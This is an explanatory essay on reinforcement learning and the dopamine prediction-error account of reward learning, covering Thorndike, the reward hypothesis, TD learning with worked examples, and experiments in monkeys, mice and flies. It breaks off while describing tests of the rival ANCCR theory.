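# Reward in Brains and Machines, and Whether Pursuing It Defines Human Intelligence

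## Reward, goals and what is being claimed about intelligence

Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from a signal that scores their results. People, rats and fruit flies all do it, and by the early 1950s engineers had built machines that did it too. Psychology, neuroscience and computer science share a theory of reinforcement learning, and some researchers have gone further, concluding that intelligence, in people as much as in machines, is a matter of getting reward. Judging that conclusion requires separating several ideas that sound alike, beginning with reward.

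### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose a hungry rat is at the foot of a T-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm. The rat is the agent, the thing that learns and acts. Its state is its present situation, such as being in the corridor, at the junction or in one of the arms. In each state it can take certain actions, such as walking on, turning left or eating. Reward is a number that scores what has just happened, say 1 when the rat eats and 0 at every other step. In a real animal, some signal in the brain has to serve as this number. The rat's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. The rule may be fixed ("always turn left at the junction") or involve chance, so Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state.

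Value is the total future reward the agent can expect from a state. Theorists usually count later reward for less, multiplying it by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

value of a state = expected (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. With γ at 0.9 and a rat that always turns left, the left arm is worth 1, the junction 0.9 and the corridor 0.81. If the rat instead turns left or right at random, and going right ends the trial without food, the junction is worth only 0.45. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state, and a state can have value even if no reward ever arrives there. In *Reinforcement learning*, the philosopher Julia Haas gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is almost certainly not rewarding but has value as a step on the way to the coffee.

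### From the law of effect to learning machines

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike ran the first careful experiments on the idea that results shape actions. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) describes how he shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat did something simple, such as clawing at a wire loop, and timed their escapes. One cat needed 160 seconds on its first trial in the loop box and 7 on its twenty-fourth. Its times improved unevenly (30 seconds on the second trial, then 90 on the third), with no sign of sudden insight. Thorndike thought that the useless movements dropped out while the successful one was "stamped in by the resulting pleasure". Another box opened whenever the cat licked itself. The cats learned this too, although licking has no sensible connection with opening a door, and in time the lick shrank to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the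 tongue.

Thorndike drew the law of effect from such results. An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction accompanies or closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. The law does not require the cat to expect food or understand the latch. Thorndike wrote that relief from a difficulty acts "only as a premium to the connection". He believed that this law and a law of exercise, under which repetition alone also strengthens a response, explained all learning.

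Thorndike's law of effect needs a definition of satisfaction that does not rest on guesses about how cats feel. He called a state of affairs satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to reach or keep it. A satisfying state need not be beneficial, and he gave overeating, drunkenness and morphine as examples. Later work suggests that this definition still ties learning too closely to attraction. In *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons in regulating innate and learned behaviors*, Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) switched on the whole population of fruit-fly neurons that signal reward by releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger. The flies avoided the stimulation while it lasted but were later drawn to the cues that had come with it. A signal can evidently teach an animal to approach a cue even when the animal avoids the signal itself. Reward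 in the technical sense means this teaching signal, which is distinct from pleasure.

Thorndike also saw that delay weakens the effect. He reasoned that a cat would soon learn to turn a button that opened the door after one second, but would almost certainly never learn it if the door took 500 seconds to open. Much of what matters to an animal comes late, so an animal that could learn only from immediate satisfaction would learn little. The later theory solves this problem with value. Once the rat has learned that the left arm leads to food, reaching the left arm can reinforce the turn that led there, and credit passes back step by step to the corridor.

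Computer scientists took up both parts of this. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a machine made of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position, then after the game added beads for the moves the machine had played if it had won and removed them if it had lost. Over the following decades Richard Sutton, Barto and others developed temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate of value using the next one, and in 1989 Chris Watkins combined these methods with the mathematics of optimal control. By 1992 a program by Gerald Tesauro had learned backgammon through temporal-difference learning, and its successors surpassed the best human players.

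### Goals and intelligence

A definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, links a method for learning to a theory of intelligence. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes advantages such as physical strength or wealth. McCarthy added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees.

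Sutton puts more weight on goals. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is, for him, "the essence of intelligence", and that a system without goals is merely a behaving system. He endorsed McCarthy's definition at the same point in the conversation, and later described intelligence as taking the stream of sensation, action and reward that makes up a life and changing the actions to increase the reward.

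McCarthy's definition of intelligence refers to goals but not to reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis links the two by claiming that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) spells out what follows from holding both views. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal amounts to maximising reward, then fully solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Someone can accept McCarthy's definition and reject this conclusion by denying that every goal takes that form.

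It is also hard to say what having a goal means. In a 2016 essay, summarised in Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, Sutton asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he answered that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of it that way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a similar position on measurement. It argues that tests for goal-directedness only indicate how well a formal model fits the system, and cannot measure goal-directedness objectively. Sutton was stricter in the interview with Patel, though. When Patel suggested that a language model has the goal of predicting the next word, Sutton said this was not a goal because predicting a word does not influence what comes next in the world.

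### Three claims about reward

The statement that the mind optimises reward can mean three things. It can mean that the mind learns from reward, in that a reward signal shaped its behaviour. It can mean that the mind is describable as maximising reward, in that someone could write down a reward function which its behaviour would maximise. Or it can mean that the mind aims at reward, in that it represents reward and acts to get it. The first meaning concerns a system's history, the second its behaviour, and the third what goes on inside it.

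If winning is the reward, a chess program can aim at reward without learning from it or maximising it. The commercial programs that McCarthy had in mind played well mainly by brute force, looking at hundreds of thousands of positions. Such a program might score each position it foresees by its estimated chance of winning and pick the move that leads to the best score. It would aim at winning in a plain sense, even if its programmers wrote the scoring rule by hand and no win or loss had ever changed it. If the rule were bad, the program would lose most of its games and so fail to maximise reward.

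The program could be replaced with a list that pairs every position in some simple endgame with the best move. The list would play perfectly, and an observer can describe its play as maximising wins, but it has learned nothing and contains nothing that represents winning. Michie's matchboxes could also be built for the same endgame and trained for only a dozen games. Wins and losses would have changed the stock of beads, but no bead would represent winning and the play would still be poor.

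Describing a system as maximising reward is not very informative unless the choice of reward function is restricted. Without a restriction, an observer can fit a reward function to any fixed policy by setting the reward to 1 whenever the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. By that standard, even a stone lying in a field maximises reward. The description is more informative when the observer names the reward in advance, as with winning at chess, or finds a reward function much simpler than a list of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

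People are harder to classify than chess programs. A smoker who lights up at the sight of an ashtray looks like a clear case of learning from reward without aiming at it. Psychologists have a test for this, and *Investigating habits*, a 2014 review, describes an early version by Adams. He trained animals to press a lever for a reward, paired the reward with a drug that made them sick, and then let them press again with no reward on offer. Animals with only moderate training pressed less. They had not yet tried pressing for the spoiled reward, so they must have been guided by what they expected the lever to bring. If they had pressed as much as before, the pressing would have counted as a habit.

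Smokers resemble those animals more than the ashtray story suggests. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, reviews experiments in which people chose tobacco less as soon as they had smoked their fill or seen health warnings, and he concludes that habit plays a smaller part in human addiction than goal-directed choice. Cues still have some influence. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* discusses an experiment in which smoking beforehand reduced people's craving and their work for cigarettes, but did not reduce the extra effort that a tobacco cue prompted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smokers still worked for cigarettes at a high rate and presumably knew that the craving would return.

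Even a smoker who passes the test as goal-directed may be aiming at the cigarette rather than at reward. The test shows only that the expected worth of an outcome guides the action, not that the person represents the brain's reward signal or wants it. Mice have come closer to working for the signal itself. In experiments covered by *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a 2023 review, mice learned to press a lever that stimulated their own dopamine neurons, and some kept pressing when a foot shock came with it. But Thorndike's stamping-in and a desire for dopamine would explain the pressing equally well. Experimenters face a related problem when they set the reward in a task because, as *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) points out, the subjects' preferences may not match it.

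### What "defining feature" could mean

Calling the pursuit of reward the defining feature of human intelligence might mean that nothing could be intelligent without it. How plausible this is depends on what pursuing reward means. If it means learning from reward, hand-built chess programs count against the claim, if one follows McCarthy in calling programs of that general kind "somewhat intelligent". If it means being describable as maximising reward, the claim follows almost directly from the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues suggest that a system able to achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise expected reward at least implicitly. Neither argument gives any reason to think that an intelligent system must aim at reward.

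Or it might mean that reward is sufficient for intelligence. Michie's matchboxes learned from reward without being intelligent to any interesting degree, so learning from reward is not enough by itself. A serious version of the claim has to concern what maximising reward would demand of a capable agent in a complicated world. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) offers a version of this kind, the hypothesis that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

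Fruit flies also pursue reward, which counts against a third reading of the phrase "human intelligence", that pursuing reward sets people apart from other creatures. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, let single flies choose repeatedly between two odours in a Y-shaped arena, and rewarded some choices with a pulse of light that switched on the flies' sugar-sensing neurons. When the chances of reward differed between the odours and changed over time, the flies divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each odour had brought, as monkeys, mice and honeybees do. A rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss predicted their choices badly, so more than the last outcome guided them. Flies that lacked a dopamine receptor in the brain cells that represent odours showed no detectable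 learning.

Learning from reward is therefore too widespread to distinguish humans from other animals. Acting for an expected outcome doesn't distinguish them either, since Adams's animals did it too. Sutton would not want the third reading anyway, since he told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language a thin veneer on top. Patel had just pointed out that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. That is a fair objection to Sutton's picture of intelligence, but it doesn't show that reward is what separates humans from other animals.

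Some meditators, including those who practice Zen "just sitting", describe being awake and attentive with nothing to attain. If they are right, people are sometimes conscious without pursuing a goal, and the human mind does not always aim at reward.

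## How prediction errors drive learning, and the dopamine circuit that computes them

Under Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens a response whether or not the animal expected the reward. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin found that expectation matters. Suppose a rat has learned that a light comes before food. The experimenter then presents a sound with the light and delivers the same food. When the rat later hears the sound alone, it behaves as though the sound predicted nothing. The sound came just as close to the food as the light did, so closeness in time cannot be enough for learning. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) credit this effect, called blocking, with cementing the idea that animals learn when events violate their predictions.

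### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into an equation in 1972. In their model each cue has an associative strength V, and the reward that the animal expects on a trial is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After the trial the animal corrects each of those strengths:

V ← V + α × (reward received − reward expected)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction, and the difference in brackets is the prediction error. Blocking follows from this rule. If the light already has a strength of 1 and the food counts as 1, the error is zero when light and sound appear together, so the sound's strength stays at zero.

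The rule also implies that a reward can weaken an association. Suppose an animal learns separately that a light and a sound each predict one food pellet, and then gets one pellet when the two are presented together. It expects two pellets, so the error is −1, and with α at 0.5 each cue's prediction drops from 1 to 0.5. Rescorla found such a drop in animals, and Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, takes it to show that unexpected reinforcement drives learning, rather than reinforcement itself.

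Gershman also describes where the rule fails. Animals are slow to learn about a cue they have already met many times without consequence, even though those encounters produced no error to learn from. A more serious problem is that the rule treats a trial as one undivided event, so it cannot account for the length of a cue or the gap between cue and food. Dividing the trial into short steps and applying the rule at each step does not help. A cue that ends before the food arrives would never coincide with food and so would gain no strength, but animals do learn about such cues.

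Animals even learn about cues that have never come with food. If a tone has predicted food, and a light then comes before the tone without food, animals begin to respond to the light. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, animals should not learn to respond to the light, because no reward follows it.

### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning, the method that Sutton and Barto developed, handles both the gap and the missing food. It divides experience into short steps and gives a value to the state at each step. When the agent moves from a state s to the next state s′ and collects reward r on the way, it computes the TD error

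δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and corrects the value of the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The formula follows from the definition of value, since r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … equals r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …), and the sum in brackets is the value of the next state. If the estimates are right, V(s) therefore equals r + γV(s′) on average. Any lasting gap between the two is an error that the agent can detect one step later, without waiting for the final outcome. The agent can therefore learn from a jump in its own forecast. When a light leads to a tone that already predicts food, the forecast rises as the tone follows the light, so δ is positive and the light gains value.

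Take a cue, then a wait, then juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let every value start at 0. The cue appears at unpredictable times, so the state before it stays at 0 throughout. The first four trials run like this:

| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the wait begins | Error at the juice | Value of the cue afterwards | Value of the wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
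| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On trial 1 the juice is a complete surprise, and half of this prediction error is added to the value of the wait. The cue's value stays at 0 because the wait was still worth 0 when it followed the cue. On trial 2 the wait is worth 0.5 when it follows the cue, so the cue's value rises to 0.25. The error at the juice halves on each trial while the cue's value climbs. After many trials both values reach 1, the juice produces no error, and the only remaining error occurs when the cue appears.

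Now suppose the juice doesn't come on trial 5. The wait is worth 0.94 and nothing follows it, so δ is 0 + 0 − 0.94 = −0.94, and the wait's value falls to 0.47. The cue's value still rises on that trial, to 0.81, because the agent updated it before the juice failed to come. The cue loses value only on trial 6, when it leads to a wait worth 0.47. The error is then −0.34, and the cue's value drops to 0.64. The negative error moves back one state per trial, just as the original positive error did.

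### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched these errors to the firing of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Between 55 and 80% of the neurons fired similar short bursts when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or got fruit juice in its mouth, but not when it felt a puff of air on its hand or got a drop of saline in its mouth. In one task, the monkey earned juice by touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons fired in response to the light instead of the juice.

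When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below the resting rate at the moment the juice would have come. Nothing signaled that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time. The three responses correspond to the errors in the worked example: a burst at unexpected juice before training (1), a burst at the cue after training (1), and a dip when expected juice didn't come (−1).

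This match relies on an assumption about timing. In the 1997 model, a cue has a separate adjustable weight for every moment after it begins. Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods. The model also fails when juice comes early. The weights for later moments still apply, so the model still predicts juice at the usual time and produces a negative error when none arrives. Real dopamine neurons respond to juice that comes half a second early but do not dip afterwards.

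In *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, Starkweather and Uchida (2021) explain the missing dip by proposing that the brain infers which state it is probably in. An animal that has just had its juice can infer that the trial is over and expect nothing more. They support this with an experiment in which reward came between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds after a cue, on every trial in one version and on 90% of trials in the other. The dopamine response grew larger for later rewards only in the 90% version. The longer an animal waits in that version, the more reason it has to think that no reward is coming, so a late reward surprises it more. In this account, dopamine still signals a TD error, but the error is computed from the animal's guesses about which state it is in.

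### The circuit and its synapses

Most dopamine neurons lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, those in the substantia nigra send their axons to the dorsal striatum, and those in the ventral tegmental area project mainly to the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The striatum is a large structure deep in the forebrain that also receives input from the cortex. Its principal cells are of two types, D1 and D2 neurons, which carry different dopamine receptors. Both types inhibit the cells they connect to.

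Dopamine axons and inputs from the cortex form synapses on the same tiny spines of striatal neurons. This arrangement suggests how the parts of the TD equation might map onto the brain. Activity in the cortex could represent the current state (the light is on, a second has passed), the strengths of the synapses from cortex to striatum could store each state's value, and dopamine could adjust those strengths.

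There is a difficulty about timing here too. Nerve impulses last a few milliseconds, while the juice may come a second or more after the activity that deserves the credit. Dopamine also reaches a great many synapses at once, most of which had nothing to do with the juice. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review a theory that deals with both points. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, they leave a temporary flag there, the eligibility trace, which fades with time. The flag changes nothing by itself. A lasting change needs a further signal, such as dopamine, while the flag is still up:

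change in strength ∝ eligibility trace × dopamine signal

The same broadcast thus changes only the synapses flagged by recent use. A burst strengthens them, and a signal below the baseline weakens them. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) reports that in D1 neurons, a dopamine burst enlarges a spine only if it arrives within a few seconds after the two cells have fired together. A flag that lasts a few seconds would cover Thorndike's imagined door that opens after one second, but not the one that takes 500 seconds.

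Dopamine can change striatal responses without any natural reward. Oettl, Scheller and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic dopamine reinforces distinct striatal stimulus encoding in the olfactory tubercle*, gave awake mice two flower odours and used light to trigger a burst of dopamine release in part of the ventral striatum whenever a particular one appeared. The mice never got a reward. Striatal neurons that the paired odour excited came to respond more strongly to it, while their response to the other odour stayed the same. The change lasted for at least 20 minutes after the stimulation stopped, and the mice also sniffed faster at the paired odour. In another experiment, when mice learned which odour brought a real reward, striatal neurons tended to fire slightly before the dopamine neurons they were coordinated with. That order fits a loop in which dopamine changes striatal responses and the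 striatum in turn sends signals to the dopamine neurons, but it doesn't prove that the striatal neurons drive the dopamine neurons.

### One signal for values and for actions

Predicting juice is of little use to a monkey that does nothing about it. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that the error that corrects predictions can also shape behaviour, if the animal repeats actions that come with a rise in dopamine and avoids those that come with a fall. Computer scientists call the arrangement an actor and a critic. The critic estimates values, and the actor holds a preference for each action in each state. The same δ trains both:

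critic: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

actor: preference for the action just taken ← preference + βδ

where β is the actor's own learning rate. The rat in the T-shaped maze shows how the two work together. With γ at 0.9 and a rat that turns at random, the junction is worth 0.45 and the left arm 1. A left turn gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.45 = 0.45, and a right turn, which ends the trial without food, gives −0.45. The actor becomes more inclined to turn left and less inclined to turn right, even though neither turn has itself brought any food. As left turns become the norm, the critic raises the junction's value towards 0.9, the error on a left turn shrinks to zero and the actor stops changing. The rat learns from reward here without having to aim at it.

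Many researchers place the critic in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal striatum. Support for this is mixed in experiments where mice press levers to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) studied the neurons that supply the dorsal striatum. Untrained mice readily learned to press for stimulation alone. They did not tire of it as they would of food, and they adjusted their rate of pressing when the number of presses required for each stimulation changed. So far, these results are consistent with an actor in the dorsal striatum.

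But Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, also reinforced an action by stimulating neurons in the ventral tegmental area, whose axons go mainly to the ventral striatum. Their stimulation imitated the burst of about 200 milliseconds that follows a natural reward. Either the ventral striatum also has some influence over actions, or its signals reach the actor by another route.

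### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

Blocking tests whether dopamine neurons signal an error or simply respond to reward. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes recordings in which the neurons' firing does not dip when no reward follows a blocked cue, because nothing had led the animal to expect one. The neurons do fire when a reward follows the blocked cue alone. Similarly, if an animal has learned that a cue means no reward, the neurons do not respond when no reward comes, but they fire a strong burst when one does.

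Recordings cannot establish that the burst causes learning, so researchers use optogenetics, making chosen neurons sensitive to light and switching them on or off with a laser. Starkweather and Uchida review several such experiments. Steinberg and colleagues repeated Kamin's procedure in rats, but stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, although the original cue would normally have blocked that learning. The stimulation had apparently restored the prediction error that the earlier training had removed. Keiflin and colleagues got a similar result. Rats normally learn about an added cue if the reward grows larger at the same time, and stimulating dopamine neurons had the same effect as a larger reward.

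Chang and colleagues did the reverse, silencing dopamine neurons. Their animals first learned that each of two cues predicted three food pellets. They then received both cues together with six pellets, while still receiving one of the cues by itself with its usual three. The animals got as much food as they expected, so neither cue should have lost value. But when the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons while the animals ate the last three of the six pellets, the animals later responded less to the other cue, as if it had been followed by less food than expected.

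All of these tests concern dopamine at the time of reward. The TD account also requires the dopamine burst at a cue to drive learning, since that is how value passes back to earlier states. Maes and colleagues tested this with second-order conditioning. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes how they taught rats that a tone meant food, then presented a light before the tone and silenced dopamine neurons as the light gave way to the tone. The rats learned less about the light. In a separate blocking experiment, the same group silenced the neurons at the start of an established cue and found that the cue still blocked learning about a second one. If the burst had carried the cue's value itself, silencing it should have prevented the blocking. Starkweather and Uchida find the design compelling but note that the value signal could have rebounded once the laser silencing the neurons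 was turned off. Maes and colleagues did not record the neurons, so their experiment cannot rule this out.

Prediction errors also affect choices. When Parker and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons at the outcome of a choice between two levers, mice became less likely to choose the lever they had just pressed. A later study found that stimulating or silencing the neurons changed future choices when done at the outcome, but not when done before it. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two neutral pictures. Both led to juice, and one also led to stimulation of the monkeys' dopamine neurons. The neurons came to respond more strongly to that picture, and the monkeys preferred it within 20 to 25 repetitions.

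This is good evidence that dopamine bursts drive learning, but it doesn't show what is learned. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which rats had their dopamine neurons stimulated while they learned about cues. The rats learned to associate the cues with whatever came next, even if that was another cue of no value. The cues did not acquire value of their own, as a simple TD rule predicts they would. An ordinary blocking test can't distinguish these two kinds of learning, because either would make a rat expect food and respond to the added cue.

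### A subtraction built into the circuit

If dopamine neurons signal the TD error, some part of the brain has to subtract one value from the next. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for this step in mice in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. Natural rewards trigger learning all over the brain, so the team instead used a laser to stimulate dopamine axons in the lateral nucleus accumbens, adjusting it for each mouse to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water does. Each mouse smelled an odour for one second, and on three trials out of four the laser stimulation followed half a second later. No stimulation followed a second odour.

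Over days of training, five mice developed the pattern that the monkeys had shown. Dopamine rose at the odour that predicted stimulation, dipped when the stimulation failed to come, and responded less to predicted stimulation. Mice whose axons did not respond to the laser showed none of these changes. But the learned responses were only around 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that stimulating a small area on one side of the brain may be too weak, or that natural rewards provide something that the stimulation lacks.

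Recordings in the striatum showed that training made D1 neurons in the stimulated area fire more in response to the predictive odour and stay more active through the trial. D2 neurons did not change in this way. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine release itself, as expected if they represent value, because value depends only on future reward.

The team then used light to drive D1 neurons directly in mice with no training in the task, using seven patterns that included steady trains of pulses and upward and downward ramps. The D1 neurons followed the patterns faithfully, but the dopamine neurons fired briefly when a steady train began and dipped when it ended. A downward ramp produced a burst at its start and then a long depression, and an upward ramp produced a large dip when it stopped. The dopamine neurons responded as a circuit that measures change would, although the mice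 had no training that could have taught them this response.

A brief pulse of D1 activity produces a fast rise in dopamine firing, which peaks within 50 to 100 milliseconds, and then a slower dip. Dopamine firing at any moment therefore reflects current D1 activity minus D1 activity shortly before, which is the γV(s′) − V(s) part of the TD error. The early rise is surprising because D1 neurons are inhibitory and some connect directly to the midbrain. They presumably silence other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons. Campbell and colleagues place the subtraction somewhere between the firing of the D1 neurons and the firing of the dopamine neurons, but they have not identified the cells that perform it.

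The balance of excitation and inhibition in this small circuit might set how heavily an animal discounts the future. If value holds steady at V and no reward comes, the TD error is γV − V, or −(1 − γ)V. This is zero without discounting (γ = 1), but when γ is below 1 it is negative, and more so for larger V. Under steady stimulation, the dopamine signal did settle below its baseline, and it settled lower when the pulses came faster. This happens because the circuit's slow dip outweighs its fast rise, so successive pulses leave a net deficit. A model with a free discount factor fitted the data clearly better than one that measured only change. For single dopamine neurons, the better model gave a γ of about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for roughly half as much as an immediate one.

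Laser light activates many D1 neurons in synchrony, whereas a learned odour had strengthened the responses of only some striatal cells. To check that the region matters in ordinary learning, the team taught another group of mice that an odour meant water, then injected a drug that suppressed activity in the lateral nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour and much more to the water that followed, as if the odour had become a weaker predictor. Their response to water that came without a cue stayed the same. Novel odours still produced the usual response, so the drug had not just dulled the neurons' reaction to smells. The same two-phase response to D1 stimulation also appeared in both parts of the dorsal striatum that the team tested.

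In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Nathaniel Daw of Princeton called the study beautiful and said that it strengthened the prediction-error model, but noted that how the brain determines a reward's value is still unclear. The experiment could not have settled that question, because the circuit supplies the difference between successive values and the laser stood in for the reward term r. Kauê Costa pointed out that other brain regions may have contributed because the mice were awake, and that a change in choices after odour training would have been more convincing than the facial movements the team measured. Some mice showed the neural changes with no detectable change in movement.

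Vijay Namboodiri told Mesa that the results do not completely rule out his own theory, in which animals learn by looking back from a meaningful event to its likely causes. Naoshige Uchida, who led the work, does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine. The experiments support the narrower claim that even before mice are trained in the task, they have a circuit that computes a temporal difference, and that its output contributes to learning about natural rewards.

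### Differences between neurons, and evidence from people

The equations so far give each state a single value, as though every dopamine neuron signalled the same error. Because that value is an average, it doesn't capture risk. For example, a cue that always brings half a drop of juice has the same value as one that brings either a full drop or nothing, with equal chances. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons distinguish such cues through a distributional code, in which different neurons learn different predictions for the same cue.

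The mechanism needs only a small change to the update rule, which gives each unit one learning rate for positive errors, α⁺, and another for negative errors, α⁻. For the gamble between 1 and 0, a unit's prediction settles where its average increases and decreases cancel, at V = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). A unit that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones settles at 0.75, a unit with the opposite ratio settles at 0.25, and a balanced unit settles at the true average of 0.5. For the sure half-drop, all three settle at 0.5. The spread of predictions across the population therefore carries information about the range of possible rewards. Experimenters can look for this code in recordings, since a reward of 0.6 after the gamble should produce a positive error in the pessimistic unit, which predicts 0.25, and a negative error in the optimistic unit, which predicts 0.75.

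Neurons may also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. Campbell and colleagues compare their discount factor with those from two other groups that recorded dopamine neurons. Masset and colleagues found almost the same value, 0.56 per second, while Sousa and colleagues found about 0.9. Masset and colleagues also found that each neuron keeps its own discount factor from one task to another. Under a single γ, each extra second of delay should reduce a reward's value by the same proportion, but the choices of people and animals are known to show a much steeper drop over the first moments of delay than over later ones. A mixture of discount factors could explain this. For example, if one neuron has a γ of 0.9 and another has a γ of 0.5, the average of their values falls by 30% in the first second, but by only 12% of what is left in the sixth.

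Evidence from people is less direct, because researchers can record single neurons in the human midbrain only during brain surgery. Schultz and colleagues ran a TD model on simple card-choice tasks like those given to people, and its choices matched human behaviour well. Oettl and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which activity in the human ventral striatum reflected predicted reward. That location fits the role of a critic, but the imaging measures blood flow, which many processes besides dopamine release can change. People who discount delayed money more steeply are more likely to smoke or drink heavily. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the balance of excitation and inhibition in the D1 circuit could underlie such differences, but nobody has yet tested whether that balance predicts how patient an individual mouse or person is.

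## Competing accounts of what dopamine signals

Vijay Namboodiri's rival theory to TD learning is that an animal that gets a reward searches its memory for what came before it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that looking back is easier than forecasting, because an animal meets many sights and sounds but few lead to anything that matters. They call the theory ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

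### Looking back for causes

Some events, such as the taste of sugar, matter to an animal without any learning. In ANCCR, every event leaves a memory trace that fades with time. When sugar arrives after a tone, the animal compares the tone's trace at that moment with the trace's average level. If the trace is reliably stronger than average when sugar arrives, the tone precedes sugar more often than expected by chance and may cause it to arrive.

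This comparison concerns how often the tone came before sugar. To prepare for sugar, the animal needs to know how often sugar comes after the tone, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(sugar after tone) = P(tone before sugar) × (rate of sugar ÷ rate of tones)

Suppose an animal gets sugar 10 times an hour, hears the tone 20 times an hour, and hears it before 9 of the 10 sugar deliveries. The formula gives 0.9 × 10/20 = 0.45, which is correct because sugar followed 9 of the 20 tones.

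The animal then combines the backward and forward measures, each corrected for chance, into a net contingency. Once this passes a threshold, the animal treats the tone as a cause of sugar. The tone now matters too, so the animal starts looking for its causes. Dopamine signals how much the animal should search for causes of the current event, adjusted for those it already knows.

Because of that adjustment, the signal often looks like a prediction error. An animal familiar with sugar has a large dopamine response to the sugar when no cue explains it. Once the tone explains the sugar, the response to the sugar shrinks and the response to the tone grows. In simulations by Jeong and colleagues, ANCCR also reproduced blocking, the dip in dopamine when an expected reward doesn't come, and the effects of switching dopamine neurons on or off at the time of reward. Much of the classic evidence for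 TD errors therefore fits ANCCR too.

### Eleven tests

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which they expected the theories' predictions to differ. In mice, they measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for TD errors was strongest.

In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. TD learning predicts that the first drops will produce the largest dopamine response, because the mouse expects nothing, and that the response will then shrink a little as the mouse learns that sugar comes in this place. ANCCR predicts that the response will rise, because the animal starts with almost no memory of sugar. The response rose in all eight mice. A growing taste for sugar does not explain the rise, because the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. The response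 was also larger after a longer wait, whereas TD learning predicts a larger response to a drop that comes early.

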